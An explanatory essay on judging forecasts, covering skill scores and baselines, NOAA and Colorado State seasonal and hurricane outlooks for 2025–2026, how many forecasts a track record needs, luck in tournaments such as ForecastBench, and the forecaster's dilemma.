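Meteorologists usually compare a forecaster with a baseline by means of a skill score, which gives the forecaster's improvement as a share of the greatest improvement possible:

> skill score = (forecaster's score − baseline's score) / (perfect score − baseline's score)

A perfect Brier score is 0, so for Brier scores this simplifies to 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score). A skill score of 1 is perfect, 0 means no better than the baseline, and a negative score means worse. The general formula works with any average score. Seasonal outlooks use a version called the Heidke score, which is based on counts of correct categories.

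The same forecasts can get different skill figures, depending on what they are compared with. The forecaster in the ten-day example scored 0.22. Her skill is 34% compared with someone who picks probabilities at random between 0% and 100%, who would score 0.33 on average. It is 12% compared with someone who says 50% every day, and 8% compared with someone who says 40% every day, the actual frequency of rain.

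The baseline matters even more for rare events. If something happens 10% of the time, a person who always forecasts 10% gets a Brier score of 0.09, as Hoessly points out. That looks far better than the rain forecaster's 0.22, but it represents zero skill relative to the long-run frequency. A forecaster who scored 0.10 on the same events would do worse than someone who always said 10%, yet she could truthfully advertise an error less than half the rain forecaster's.

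Jolliffe and Stephenson prove in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that no proper score that averages separate grades for each forecast can give all unskilled forecasters the same mark, so skill has no natural zero. Under such a score, "always 10%" and "always 50%" must earn different marks for most events, though neither takes any skill. The same forecasts can therefore have negative skill compared with always forecasting the long-run frequency and positive skill compared with random guesses. Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest that a forecaster should have to beat the best unskilled strategy. This seems right for public forecasts, because forecasters will otherwise pick whichever baseline is easiest to beat.

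The baseline should also be one that somebody could have used at the time. In Brier's ten sample forecasts, it rained three times. On the 0-to-1 scale, the forecasts scored 0.095, a constant 30% would have scored 0.21, and a constant 20%, which Brier supposed to be the long-run frequency, would have scored 0.22. Nobody knew beforehand that it would rain three times, so he thought the forecaster deserved credit for noticing a wetter spell than usual. A baseline computed from the same events also lets a forecaster gain slightly by reporting probabilities that differ from what she believes, because the outcomes affect both her score and the baseline's. Gneiting and Raftery note that this advantage fades as the number of independent forecasts grows. Fixing the baseline in advance from older data removes it.

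ForecastBench shows how much the apparent skill of a forecast can depend on the baseline it is compared with. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and most entrants are shown a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. In its Brier Index, where higher is better, forecasting 50% every time earns 50. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous author, calculated in the forum post *The Copier Line* that repeating the price would earn 70.93 on these questions. The benchmark's own AI models typically earned 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. With the price, they therefore scored well above 50 but lower than if they had copied it. Of 527 entries with enough settled questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price.

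In August 2026, the superforecasters scored 4.67 points above the copying line, and a system from the company Cassi AI scored 5.67 points above it. The superforecasters' published index had fallen by 4.7 points in four months, although they had made no new forecasts since 2024. ForecastBench adjusts scores for the difficulty of each question and then reports them relative to the whole pool, which had become harder. Before that second step, the superforecasters' margin over the market price on the due date had not changed.

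## How are seasonal outlooks judged?

A seasonal outlook gives the odds of an outcome over a whole season, such as a warm winter or a quiet hurricane season, rather than predicting the weather on any one day. The Climate Prediction Center, part of NOAA, issues three-month outlooks of temperature and precipitation for the United States every month. It also publishes how they turned out, so anyone can compare its record with climatology, the long-run frequency of each outcome for that place and season.

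### Three categories and "equal chances"

For each place and season, the center sorts 30 past years from coldest to warmest. The ten coldest define "below normal", the ten warmest define "above normal", and the ten in between define "near normal". It does the same for precipitation, from driest to wettest. Someone who knows nothing about the coming season should therefore give each category a 33.3% chance.

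When forecasters favor a warm season, they raise the odds of "above normal" and usually take the same amount from "below normal". The Climate Prediction Center's *How to Read the 3-class Three-Month Outlook maps* gives the example of a 40% chance of "above", which leaves 33.3% for "near" and 26.7% for "below". If the favored category reaches 70%, the opposite category stays at 3.3% and "near" shrinks.

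These conventions let the center show three probabilities as one number on a map. Huug van den Dool, a forecaster at the center, wrote in 2012 that an unwritten rule required every forecast to fit on a single map. As a result, forecasters cannot show that they expect either a warm season or a cold one, but probably nothing in between. They also rarely favor "near normal", because a modest shift toward warmth makes warm seasons more likely and cold ones less likely but hardly changes the odds of the middle category. Van den Dool says it would take very high skill to raise those odds by even seven percentage points.

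Forecasters mark the map "EC", for "equal chances", where their tools favor neither extreme. The label means that a very warm season and a very cold one are each as likely as in any other year, so it is not a forecast of normal weather. The odds in an EC area may still lean slightly toward one extreme, because the center, according to van den Dool, uses the label wherever an area's odds don't reach 40% at any point.

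The categories don't show how unusual a season will be. Rutz (2018), of the National Weather Service, warned water managers that a precipitation outlook doesn't indicate how far above or below the median the total will be. A 60% chance of a wet winter could mean a 60% chance of slightly more rain than usual.

### Counting the hits

On the center's verification page, a visitor can choose any past season, see maps of the forecast and the outcome, and download the data behind both. The page also gives a grade, the Heidke skill score. To calculate it, the center divides the country into grid squares and counts a hit wherever the category with the highest odds occurred:

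> Heidke score = 100 × (H − E) / (T − E)

The score is 100 × (H − E) / (T − E), where H is the number of hits, T is the number of squares, and E is the number of hits expected from random guessing. With three equally likely categories, E is T/3, so a forecast that hits 50 squares out of 100 scores 100 × (50 − 33.3) / (100 − 33.3) = 25. A perfect forecast scores 100, random guessing scores 0 on average, and a forecast with no hits scores −50.

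The "equal chances" squares have no favored category. According to *Seasonal Verification Part 2*, a post on NOAA's Climate.gov, the center handles them in two ways. One version of the score counts each of them as a third of a hit, and the other leaves them out. The Climate Prediction Center's *Contiguous U.S. Gridded Seasonal Verifications* (2026) gives both versions for May to July 2026:

| | Score where a category was favored | Share of the map | Score for the whole map |
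|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 50.0 | 86.6% | 43.3 |
| Precipitation | 17.2 | 41.4% | 7.1 |

The first column implies that the temperature forecast was right in two-thirds of the squares where it favored a category, and the precipitation forecast in about 45%. The last column is the product of the other two.

A forecaster can raise one version of the score at the expense of the other. Suppose she has a 60% chance of a hit in each of 20 squares and a 40% chance in each of the other 80. If she picks a category only in the first 20, she can expect to score 40 where she made a choice but only 8 for the whole map. If she picks one everywhere, she can expect 16 on both. Caution therefore raises the score for the squares where she made a choice but lowers the score for the whole map. The center publishes both scores and the share of the map covered, so readers can see how cautious its forecasters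 were.

From 1995 to about 2014, the temperature outlooks averaged 22 where they favored a category and 12 for the whole map. A score of 22 means they were right about 48% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Scores varied widely, and forecasts issued a month apart could go from clearly useful to worse than guessing. The desert Southwest had the highest scores and the central plains had the lowest. The 50 for early summer 2026 was therefore unusually good and is little guide to the next outlook. Null's *CPC Winter Seasonal Forecast Verification* quotes the center's advice to follow its scores over time, because any single forecast could be "way off".

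### Why a skill of 0.02 is not as bad as it looks

The Heidke score ignores the stated odds. *Seasonal Verification Part 3* points out that the score treats a 40% chance of a warm season as if it were 100%.

Some short-range hurricane forecasts from Colorado State University show how much the choice of score can matter. In *Summary of 2025 Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Activity*, Klotzbach, Bell and Silvers (2025) report six forecasts, each giving the odds that a two-week period would have low, normal or high activity. The favored category occurred in four of the six, for a Heidke score of 50. In the other two, the team had given the category that occurred only a 15% chance. One of those two forecasts gave a 65% chance of normal activity for two weeks in September that had no storms. On the logarithmic score, where lower is better, the six forecasts average 0.96, only 12% better than the 1.10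 for climatology, which gives each category one-third every time.

The Climate Prediction Center's other grade, the ranked probability skill score, does use the odds. It compares the forecast's ranked probability score, which accounts for the order of the categories, with the score of a forecast that gives each category a one-third chance. From 1995 to about 2014, the temperature outlooks had an average skill score of about 0.02.

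A 2% improvement is about as much as such cautious forecasts can achieve. Suppose the forecasters gave every square odds of 40%, 33.3% and 26.7%, and these were exactly right. Their score would average 0.436, against 0.444 for odds of one-third each, which is a skill of 0.02. They would be right on 40% of the squares, for a Heidke score of 10, so averages of 12 and 0.02 can describe much the same forecasts. If they could justifiably say 50% everywhere, their skill would be 0.125, and at 60% it would be 0.32. The center's forecasters very rarely go above 50%, because the climate is seldom predictable enough to justify it.

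Between 1995 and 2014, above-normal temperatures occurred almost half the time when the center gave them a 37% chance. The center also forecast cold seasons too often. The error was similar at different stated probabilities, so users could have corrected for it.

The baseline of one-third for each category may be too easy to beat. The categories are based on past years, so in a warming climate more than a third of new seasons will fall into the warmest one. Someone who marked the whole country "above normal" every month would probably have beaten that baseline without knowing anything about the coming season. A fairer test would compare the outlooks with how often each category had occurred over the previous ten or fifteen years.

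Other forecasters have found similar limits. *Verification of the First 11 Years of IRI's Seasonal Climate Forecasts* (Barnston, Li and colleagues, 2010) scored the near-global outlooks of a research institute at Columbia University. Average skill was modest, but skill depended heavily on season and place and was higher in the tropics. A single average can therefore understate an outlook's value to farmers in some regions and overstate it in others.

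### Scoring the 2026 hurricane outlook

In May 2026, NOAA gave a 55% chance of a below-normal Atlantic hurricane season, a 35% chance of a near-normal one and a 10% chance of an above-normal one. These categories depend on accumulated cyclone energy (ACE), which combines the strength and duration of all the storms. NOAA sets the boundaries at 73.0 and 126.1 units, which divide the seasons from 1951 to 2020 into approximate thirds. A one-third chance for each category is therefore a reasonable baseline.

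The season produced about 20 units, according to WLRN's *Powerful El Niño brings Atlantic hurricane activity to historic lows in 2026* (2026), a report by a Miami public radio station. It was clearly below normal. NOAA's running totals were 55% and 90%, and a perfect forecast would have had 100% for both:

> NOAA's score = (0.55 − 1)² + (0.90 − 1)² = 0.2125
>
> Baseline's score = (0.333 − 1)² + (0.667 − 1)² = 0.556
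>
> Skill = 1 − 0.2125/0.556 = 0.62

In August, NOAA changed its odds to 75%, 20% and 5%, which raises the skill to 0.88. By then two months of the season had passed, though they are usually the quietest.

NOAA also published ranges, each with a 70% chance of containing the outcome. These did worse:

| Measure | May range | August range | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named storms | 8–14 | 7–13 | 10 |
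| Hurricanes | 3–6 | 2–6 | 1 |
| Major hurricanes | 1–3 | 0–2 | 1 |
| ACE, as a share of the 1951–2020 median | 45–115% | 30–90% | About 21% |

Both outlooks got two ranges right and two wrong. The two misses had the same cause, since a season with one hurricane will nearly always have little energy, so this record doesn't show that 70% was too high. But even the bottom of the May forecast's hurricane range was two too high. In NOAA's table of past seasons, every below-normal season had two to six hurricanes, and no Atlantic season since 1925 had produced as few as one.

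The category score does not reflect any of this. NOAA would have received the same skill score of 0.62 whether the season had 72 units of ACE or 20. The category odds show whether NOAA foresaw a quiet season, but the ranges are needed to judge whether it foresaw how quiet the season would be.

Colorado State publishes a single best estimate of accumulated cyclone energy (ACE), which makes the size of its error easy to see. Its forecasts fell through the season from 73% of the 1991–2020 average to 41%, but the outcome was 16%. The last column below compares each error with the 103-unit error from forecasting the average of 123 units.

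| Issued | Forecast, as a share of average | Forecast, in units | Error, in units | Improvement over forecasting the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 73% | 90 | 70 | 32% |
| June | 57% | 70 | 50 | 51% |
| July and August | 41% | About 50 | About 30 | 71% |

Every forecast was in the right direction, and each revision came closer to the outcome, but the August figure was still two and a half times too high. That month the university still expected four hurricanes, according to WLRN's *Forecasters expect least active Atlantic hurricane season in more than a decade* (2026). Philip Klotzbach, who leads the forecasts, acknowledged after the season that even the final ones had overestimated activity.

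Other forecasters did not get the direction right. In April, the University of Arizona predicted 20 named storms, nine hurricanes, four major hurricanes and 155 units of ACE, and the outcomes fell outside all four of its ranges. Its ACE forecast was off by 135 units, a larger error than predicting the long-run average would have produced. NC State's *2026 Hurricane Season Could See 12 to 15 Named Storms* (2026) predicted 12 to 15 named storms, six to nine hurricanes and two or three major hurricanes, and all three predictions were wrong.

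### Did NOAA "accurately forecast this season"?

NOAA's administrator, Neil Jacobs, said in the agency's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) that predicting a very strong El Niño months ahead gave it the clues it needed to "accurately forecast this season". That fairly describes the category forecast, but NOAA's ranges for hurricanes and ACE were too high in both May and August. Lowry wrote in *One Factor Stands Out in Making 2026 One of the Least Active* (2026) that the season was less active than even the lowest outlooks had predicted. It would have been more accurate to say that NOAA gave good odds on a quiet season but underestimated how quiet it would be.

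The role of El Niño also suggests a harder baseline than a one-third chance for each category. By August, NOAA put the chance of a strong or very strong El Niño during the peak months at 90%. It also reported that all but one of the past seasons with such an El Niño had been below normal. Someone who knew only those two facts could have given a below-normal season about the same chance as NOAA's 75%. Most of the skill was therefore in forecasting El Niño, which NOAA also did, and the August outlook probably added little.

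### Was 2025 an average season?

The 2025 Atlantic season produced 13 named storms, five hurricanes and four major hurricanes. The television station WSFL reported that the year "turned out to be average", while WLRN's *Hurricane expert breaks down factors behind unusual tropical season* (2025) called it above normal. NOAA's own classifications also differ. Its satellite service described "near-normal activity" in *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season Marked by High-Powered Storms, No U.S. Landfalling Hurricanes* (2025), but its Climate Prediction Center lists 2025 as above normal in its count of past seasons.

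The season was above normal by NOAA's definition, because its ACE of 133 exceeded the boundary of 126.1. But people who called it average could point out that it had 90% as many named storms, 69% as many hurricanes and 108% as much ACE as the 1991–2020 average.

Much of the confusion comes from NOAA's use of two periods to define "normal". It takes its average storm counts from 1991 to 2020 but its category boundaries from 1951 to 2020, which includes quieter decades. A season with the median accumulated cyclone energy (ACE) for 1991 to 2020, 129.5, therefore counts as "above normal". By the same boundaries, 22 of the 31 seasons from 1995 to 2025 were above normal.

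Whether the forecast succeeded depends on whether the season is called above normal or near normal. In May 2025, NOAA gave a 60% chance of an above-normal season, 30% of a near-normal one and 10% of a below-normal one. The skill of that outlook was 0.69 if the season was above normal, but −0.67 if it was near normal, which is much worse than giving each category one-third. A critic and a press officer could each choose the description that suited them after the season, so the measure and the boundaries between categories have to be fixed before it starts.

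NOAA has also changed the boundaries over the years. Under an earlier definition, an above-normal season needed more than 111 units of ACE and at least two of the following: 13 named storms, seven hurricanes and three major hurricanes. The 2025 season is above normal under that definition too. But a season with 115 units and enough storms would have been above normal then and would be near normal now. NOAA made an earlier adjustment for a good reason, to classify borderline seasons more consistently.

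The choice of baseline matters as much as how a season is labelled. The table shows scores for NOAA's May outlooks for both years, using NOAA's current definition. It compares them with two baselines, one giving each category a one-third chance and the other using how often each category had occurred from 1995 up to the year before the forecast.

| | 2025 (above normal) | 2026 (below normal) |
|---|---|---|
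| NOAA's score | 0.170 | 0.213 |
| Score for one-third each | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| Score for frequencies since 1995 | 0.108 | 1.262 |
| NOAA's skill against one-third each | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| NOAA's skill against frequencies since 1995 | −0.58 | 0.83 |

In 2025, someone who repeated the recent frequencies, giving "above normal" a 70% chance, would have beaten NOAA. The same approach failed badly in 2026, when NOAA recognized that the year would be different. Over the two years, NOAA's skill is 0.66 against a baseline that gives each category a one-third chance and 0.72 against the recent frequencies. The second baseline is more informative because it shows whether the forecasters can tell an unusual year from an ordinary one.

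### Which forecast, and which number?

Colorado State announced its 2025 results under the headline *CSU researchers successfully predict above-normal 2025 Atlantic hurricane season* (2025). The verification report by Klotzbach and colleagues calls the forecast successful on the grounds that ACE is the team's primary measure. These were the forecasts and outcomes:

| | April forecast | August forecast | Outcome | 1991–2020 average |
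|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named storms | 17 | 16 | 13 | 14.4 |
| Hurricanes | 9 | 8 | 5 | 7.2 |
| Major hurricanes | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.2 |
| ACE | 155 | 140 | 133 | 123 |

The August ACE forecast was off by 7 units, slightly better than the long-run average, which was off by 10. The April forecast was off by 22, so it was less accurate than the average even on the team's preferred measure. Both forecasts of the number of hurricanes were also less accurate than the average. The team did predict an above-normal season, as the headline states, but a reader could easily take the headline to mean that the forecast numbers were close.

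The team published everything needed to reach this less flattering verdict. Its report lists forecasts of nine measures, issued on four dates, and gives each forecast a range meant to contain the outcome about 70% of the time. By the team's count, about 72% of the ranges did. This is encouraging, but the 36 ranges all concern the same 13 storms, so they are far from 36 separate tests. None of the four ranges for the number of hurricanes contained the actual number.

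ACE is a defensible primary measure because NOAA also uses it to classify seasons. The team kept using it in 2026, when their forecast had a large error by that measure. A forecaster who picked whichever main measure had turned out best each year could report a success almost every time.

Whoever judges an outlook can also choose which date's forecast to use. NOAA's satellite service said the 2025 season fell within the agency's August ranges of 13 to 18 named storms, 5 to 9 hurricanes and 2 to 5 major hurricanes (*The 2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season Produced the Second-Most Category 5 Hurricanes*, 2025). The season had 13 named storms and five hurricanes, the lowest counts within those ranges. NOAA's May range of 6 to 10 hurricanes missed by one (FOX Weather, *2025 Atlantic hurricane season outlook*, 2025). WSFL judged the May forecast "pretty spot on" after describing it as calling for about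 half of the named storms to become hurricanes, without giving the range. A scoreboard should show the May and August forecasts separately, since a business that buys insurance in June can only use the May forecast.

### A quiet season can still be a costly one

NOAA's hurricane outlooks do not predict where storms will come ashore. That depends on the weather patterns in place as a storm approaches, which forecasters can usually predict only a few days ahead.

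The total can be a poor guide to damage in any one country, as the last two seasons show. In 2025, an above-normal year, no hurricane made landfall in the continental United States. Chantal, the only named storm that did, caused about $500 million in damage. Hurricane Melissa devastated Jamaica that same year. In 2026, one of the quietest seasons in a century, Hurricane Isaias hit Florida and caused an estimated $2 billion to $4 billion in damage. Three tropical storms caused another $1.8 billion along the Gulf Coast. WSB Radio's *Atlantic sees fewest named storms since 2014* (2026) reported that Isaias left hundreds of thousands of customers without power and that people died in Florida, Alabama and South Carolina.

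Colorado State bases its landfall odds on how often storms passed within 50 miles of each stretch of coast between 1880 and 2020, then raises or lowers them according to how much accumulated cyclone energy (ACE) it expects in the western Atlantic. In June 2026 it gave a 24% chance of a major hurricane hitting the US coast, compared with a long-run average of 43%, according to WLRN's *Colorado State updates its Atlantic Hurricane Season forecast, fewer storms predicted* (2026). Isaias had weakened to Category 2 before landfall, so no major hurricane hit. The Brier score, for which lower is better, is 0.06 for the forecast and 0.18 for the long-run average.

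That is a success on the question asked, though it would have been little comfort to people in the Florida Panhandle. The method also gives no information about the paths of individual storms. In 2025 it gave slightly higher odds than usual of a hurricane making landfall in the US, and none did. An insurer with policies along the whole coast might still use such odds to decide how much risk to take on. They are much less useful to a homeowner, because the chance of a major hurricane hitting a particular house is small in any year, and shutters are worth having whatever the seasonal odds. People deciding whether to evacuate need forecasts for individual storms, which the National Hurricane Center verifies separately. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) covers the 2025 season.

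Whether a temperature outlook should change a decision depends on the odds at which its user would act. Suppose a fuel supplier would profit from buying extra stock whenever the chance of a cold winter exceeds 36%. An outlook that raises the chance from 33% to 40% would change the supplier's decision. If the supplier needed a chance above 50%, the outlooks would almost never affect it. Someone planning a single outdoor wedding can safely ignore such small differences in odds. They are most useful to organizations that make the same kind of decision in many places or years, since those organizations can expect the gains to outweigh the mistakes.

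Users should also ask whether a claim of skill comes from real-time forecasts or from hindcasts, which apply a method to past seasons whose outcomes are already known. Colorado State's team requires at least 30 years of good hindcasts before it issues a forecast. It has still had to replace some predictors, such as rainfall in West Africa, because they became less reliable. After the 2025 season, Klotzbach told WLRN that some of the team's models had been "far too aggressive" for two years and that he expected to change them. Klotzbach and colleagues write that a few forecasts can never establish success. They say it takes long hindcasts and at least a decade of skillful real-time forecasts.

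## How much does a track record show?

A single outcome is very weak evidence about whether a probability was right. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance, a skeptic gives it 50%, and it happens, that result was only 1.4 times as likely under the forecaster's figure as under the skeptic's. Ten outcomes are better evidence, but luck still has a large effect. A forecaster who is right 70% of the time in the long run has a 65% chance of getting at least seven out of ten right, compared with 38% for one who is right 60% of the time.

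### How many forecasts are enough?

To work out how many forecasts a fair test needs, statisticians first decide how often they are willing to be wrong. Suppose the usual hit rate in some field is 60%, and a forecaster claims 70%. A two-sided 5% test has a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. A power of 80% means that if she really is right 70% of the time, the test will detect it four times out of five. The number of forecasts required is

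> n = [1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)]² / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 181

The square roots measure how much luck moves the hit rate, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the numbers of standard deviations that correspond to 5% and 80%. Over 181 forecasts, an ordinary forecaster's hit rate has a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points, so a forecaster needs a rate above about 67% to pass the test. One whose true rate is 70% will pass about 80% of the time.

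For someone who issues one outlook a year, 180 forecasts take 180 years. A weather service would have had to start in 1847 to have enough by 2026. Larger differences show up much sooner:

| True hit rate, compared with 60% | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|
| 65% | About 740 |
| 70% | About 180 |
| 80% | About 42 |
| 90% | About 16 |

Someone who makes one forecast a year can therefore demonstrate a very large advantage within a career, but not a modest one. If the 60% is another forecaster's record on different questions, each of them needs about 356 forecasts. Calibration is just as slow to check. It takes about 170 forecasts of exactly 70% to tell whether such events happen only 60% of the time, and a similar number for each other probability the forecaster uses.

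### Ten questions with one cause

These figures assume that the outcomes are independent, but outcomes often aren't. For example, a forecaster might estimate the chance that unemployment will rise next year in each of ten states. If there is a 50% chance of a national recession, and unemployment in each state has a 90% chance of rising with a recession and a 10% chance without one, the correct forecast for every state is 50%. But unemployment will probably rise in about nine of the states or in about one, and a forecaster who correctly said 50% ten times will look badly calibrated either way.

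A standard formula gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative about a hit rate:

> effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

Here r is the correlation between the outcomes of any two questions. In the recession example it is 0.64, so the ten questions count as about 1.5 independent ones. If the recession determined every answer, r would be 1 and the ten would count as one. Even a weak correlation greatly reduces the effective number of questions when every pair shares it. With r at 0.1, a hundred questions count as about nine independent ones, and no number of questions can count as more than ten.

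A forecaster who wants a convincing record should therefore look for questions whose outcomes have different causes. Getting the equivalent of 181 independent forecasts would take about 120 groups like the one above, or 1,200 questions. Forecasts for neighboring squares on a seasonal temperature map also tend to be right or wrong together, and the same may be true of a batch of AI forecasts that all depend on the pace of progress.

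Forecasters' luck is correlated. If ten economists read the same data, make the same forecast and turn out to be right, they have not provided ten separate pieces of evidence of skill. But the correlation makes it easier to compare people who answer the same questions, because much of the luck affects them all equally and cancels out.

### Hits or probabilities?

Counting hits makes the problem worse, because it discards most of the information in a forecast. Suppose half of a set of events each have a 90% chance of happening and the other half each have a 60% chance. One forecaster gives the correct probability for every event, and another says 75% for all of them. Both always favor the likelier outcome, so each is right 75% of the time, and counting hits can't distinguish them however many forecasts they make. Their expected Brier scores are 0.165 and 0.188, and about 230 forecasts would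 be enough to detect that difference by the same standards as before.

Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, calls counting successes "an extremely inefficient procedure" for comparing forecasters. His simulations show how much luck affects the results even when the scoring is good. He invented 100 events with known probabilities and gave each contestant a typical error, the usual distance between the stated and the true probability. A contestant with a typical error of 10 percentage points outscored one with an error of 15 points only 78% of the time, and one with an error of 20 points 92% of the time.

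When forecasters state no probabilities, judges still have to count hits. Counting hits requires larger samples and shows only who picks the right side more often.

### Easy questions and forgotten misses

A forecaster who chooses her own questions can improve her record without improving her forecasts. If the record is a plain average of Brier scores, where lower is better, she can also improve it by waiting until a question has become easy. A perfectly calibrated forecaster expects a score of 0.25 on an election that is a toss-up in spring, and 0.0475 if she waits until one candidate has a 95% chance of winning.

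The simplest way to compare forecasters fairly is to give everyone the same questions on the same date. That is often impractical, because volunteers drop out and specialists want to answer only what they know about. Tournament organizers therefore use relative scores. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) rescaled the scores on each of 398 questions so that every question had the same average and spread. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, compared each forecast with the median of the 11 forecasts other people had made just before it, which removes the advantage of waiting. The public site GJ Open also ranks people by how much more accurate they were than the crowd.

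Such adjustments help considerably. Dominus cites simulations by the Forecasting Research Institute in which a ranking by plain Brier scores correlated 0.64 with forecasters' true ability, and one adjusted for difficulty correlated 0.91. Even with these adjustments, an entrant could in principle gain by answering only the uncertain questions. On ForecastBench, the average entrant did better relative to the market when the market price was near 50% than when it was near 0% or 100%. The difference was 0.035 on the Brier scale, about twice the superforecasters' overall margin over the market, although the superforecasters' own mix of questions made almost no difference to their result. A relative score also depends on who else is in the crowd, so beating a weak crowd is little evidence of skill.

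People can also make their record look better by leaving out the misses. Someone who makes ten independent predictions, each with a 10% chance of coming true, has a 65% chance of at least one success. If she mentions only her successes in interviews, she will seem to have foreseen what nobody else did. A complete, dated list published in advance prevents this, as long as she can't delete entries. It doesn't stop her from filling the list with easy questions, or from keeping several lists under different names and publicizing the best.

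Whoever analyzes the record also needs to commit in advance to rules for choosing data. Karvetski and colleagues used 55,463 of the 424,764 written explanations from a forecasting tournament. They could have chosen a subset that favored their theory, so they registered their selection rules beforehand. They kept only each person's first explanation on each yes-or-no question, and only if it had at least ten words.

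### The luckiest of 527

If 1,000 people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about one of them will get all ten right. Someone who doesn't know about the other 999 could mistake that person's luck for skill.

Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries against the market price. By an ordinary test, the median of the superforecasters and a system from Cassi AI did significantly better than the market. Most entries were clearly worse, but about 90 could plausibly have been just as good as the market, and luck alone would make about two of those 90 look significantly better. After a correction for the number of tests, no entry demonstrably beat the market.

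Dominus still thinks it fair to read these two results without the correction, because other people had singled out both entrants weeks earlier. This argument is stronger for the superforecasters, who were included because of their records in earlier tournaments, than for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute had named because it already ranked above the superforecasters on the same leaderboard.

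Early leaders on a scoreboard often fall back. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the comparison, reports that four Google DeepMind models scored above the superforecasters' median on one ForecastBench leaderboard in March 2026. By April, after more questions had been settled, only one of the four still scored above the median.

In a large enough contest, the winner may not be among the best forecasters. Aldous simulated a tournament of 100 questions with 300 contestants, whose typical errors were spread evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won.

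The reason is easiest to see if every event has a true chance of 50%. A perfect forecaster always says 50% and always scores exactly 0.25. A worse forecaster who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected score of 0.26. But she has roughly a 15% chance of leaning the right way on more than 55 of the 100 questions and beating the perfect forecaster with a score below 0.25. With hundreds of such contestants, some will be very lucky. The best forecasters can't be lucky in this way, because they all give nearly the same probabilities and get nearly the same score.

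The effect was weaker when nobody was close to perfect. When errors ranged from 15 to 45 points, the better forecasters were still more likely to win, but less so than one might guess. Aldous also concedes that his contestants make independent errors, while real forecasters tend to misread the same evidence in the same direction.

The best way to check a winner's skill is to score them on new questions. If the first result was luck, the winner should fall back toward the average. But a 2015 paper by Mellers and colleagues, which Aldous quotes, reports that the superforecasters stayed accurate for two years in a row over hundreds of questions. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, describe growing evidence that accurate forecasters tend to remain accurate. Karvetski and colleagues found that the previous year's accuracy predicted a forecaster's accuracy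 better than any other measure they tried. So a long record is evidence of skill, even though first place in a single contest may not be.

### The forecaster's dilemma

People mostly ask how good a forecast was after something terrible has happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this can make the worst forecaster look like the best. If there are five financial crashes in a century, a forecaster who gives a crash a 90% chance every year has a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.01 for the crash years but 0.77 for the whole century. A forecaster who says 5% every year scores 0.90 in the crash years but 0.05 overall.

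Lerch and colleagues simulated forecasts of a quantity and found the same pattern. Each outcome was the sum of a signal, which a good forecaster could see, and noise, which nobody could. Noise made up two-thirds of the variation. One forecaster reported the signal, another always gave the long-run average of zero, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to the signal every time. The table shows their mean squared errors, where lower is better.

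| Forecaster | All 10,000 cases | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the signal | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always gives the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

Extreme outcomes tend to occur when the noise happens to be in the same direction as the signal. The highest 5% of outcomes averaged about 2.1, but the signal in those cases averaged only about 0.7, so an ideal forecaster seemed to have missed them. The extremist's forecasts averaged about 3.2, which was closer. The effect disappears when the signal is strong enough for good forecasters to predict the extremes, so it is worst in fields such as finance and earthquake forecasting, where prediction is hardest.

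Lerch and colleagues note that after the crisis of 2007 and 2008, the press focused heavily on economists who had predicted it and credited them with superior ability. Forecasters who fail to warn can be punished severely. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for not warning the public before an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, though the scientists were acquitted in 2015. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes a milder case in retail. When strawberries sell out by midday, someone soon asks why the forecast was too low, and a forecaster who expects only that question has a reason to forecast too much demand.

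One remedy is to select cases by what the forecaster said instead of by what happened. A judge can look at every year in which someone gave a crash a 90% chance and count the crashes. Another is to use a weighted score that grades the probabilities forecasters give to values above some high threshold on every occasion. This penalizes false alarms as well as missed disasters. On one such score, where lower is better, the forecaster who used the signal got 0.018 and the extremist got 0.575.

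Multiplying an ordinary score by the severity of the outcome rewards forecasters for overstating the chance of severe outcomes. Lerch and colleagues also found no obvious fix for forecasts that consist of a single number. Weighted scores cannot make up for a shortage of disasters either. In their simulations, tests based on weighted scores were generally no better at identifying the superior forecast than tests based on ordinary ones.

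### Testing a method on the past

Developers can avoid the wait by running hindcasts, which test a forecasting method on past seasons. But thirty seasons provide only thirty outcomes. By the earlier standards, that is too few to distinguish a 60% hit rate from a higher one unless the higher rate is at least about 83%.

The larger danger is that the developer fitted the method to the same data. If someone tries 20 useless predictors, each with a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The usual protection is to develop the method on some years and test it on others. This works only if the developer doesn't retest on the same years after each failure, and it doesn't help if a change in the climate or the economy makes an old pattern useless.

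AI models bring a further problem, because their training data may include the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes several ways in which later information can leak into a test on past events, and says the gold standard is to use questions that are still open and wait for the answers. Karvetski and colleagues took a similar precaution when they used a language model to grade forecasters' written explanations. The grades correlated at 0.51 with the forecasters' accuracy in the original tournament, and at 0.46 on a separate set of forecasts collected after the period covered by the model's training data. The small drop suggests that the method generalizes.

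### Finding good forecasters sooner

Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) describe the usual way to find skilled forecasters. An organizer recruits thousands of people, asks them at least 100 questions that will be settled within six to nine months, and keeps the top 2%. This works even though 100 questions are too few to rank individuals reliably, because the selected group only has to be better on average. The method doesn't help someone who needs good forecasters now or whose questions will take years to settle.

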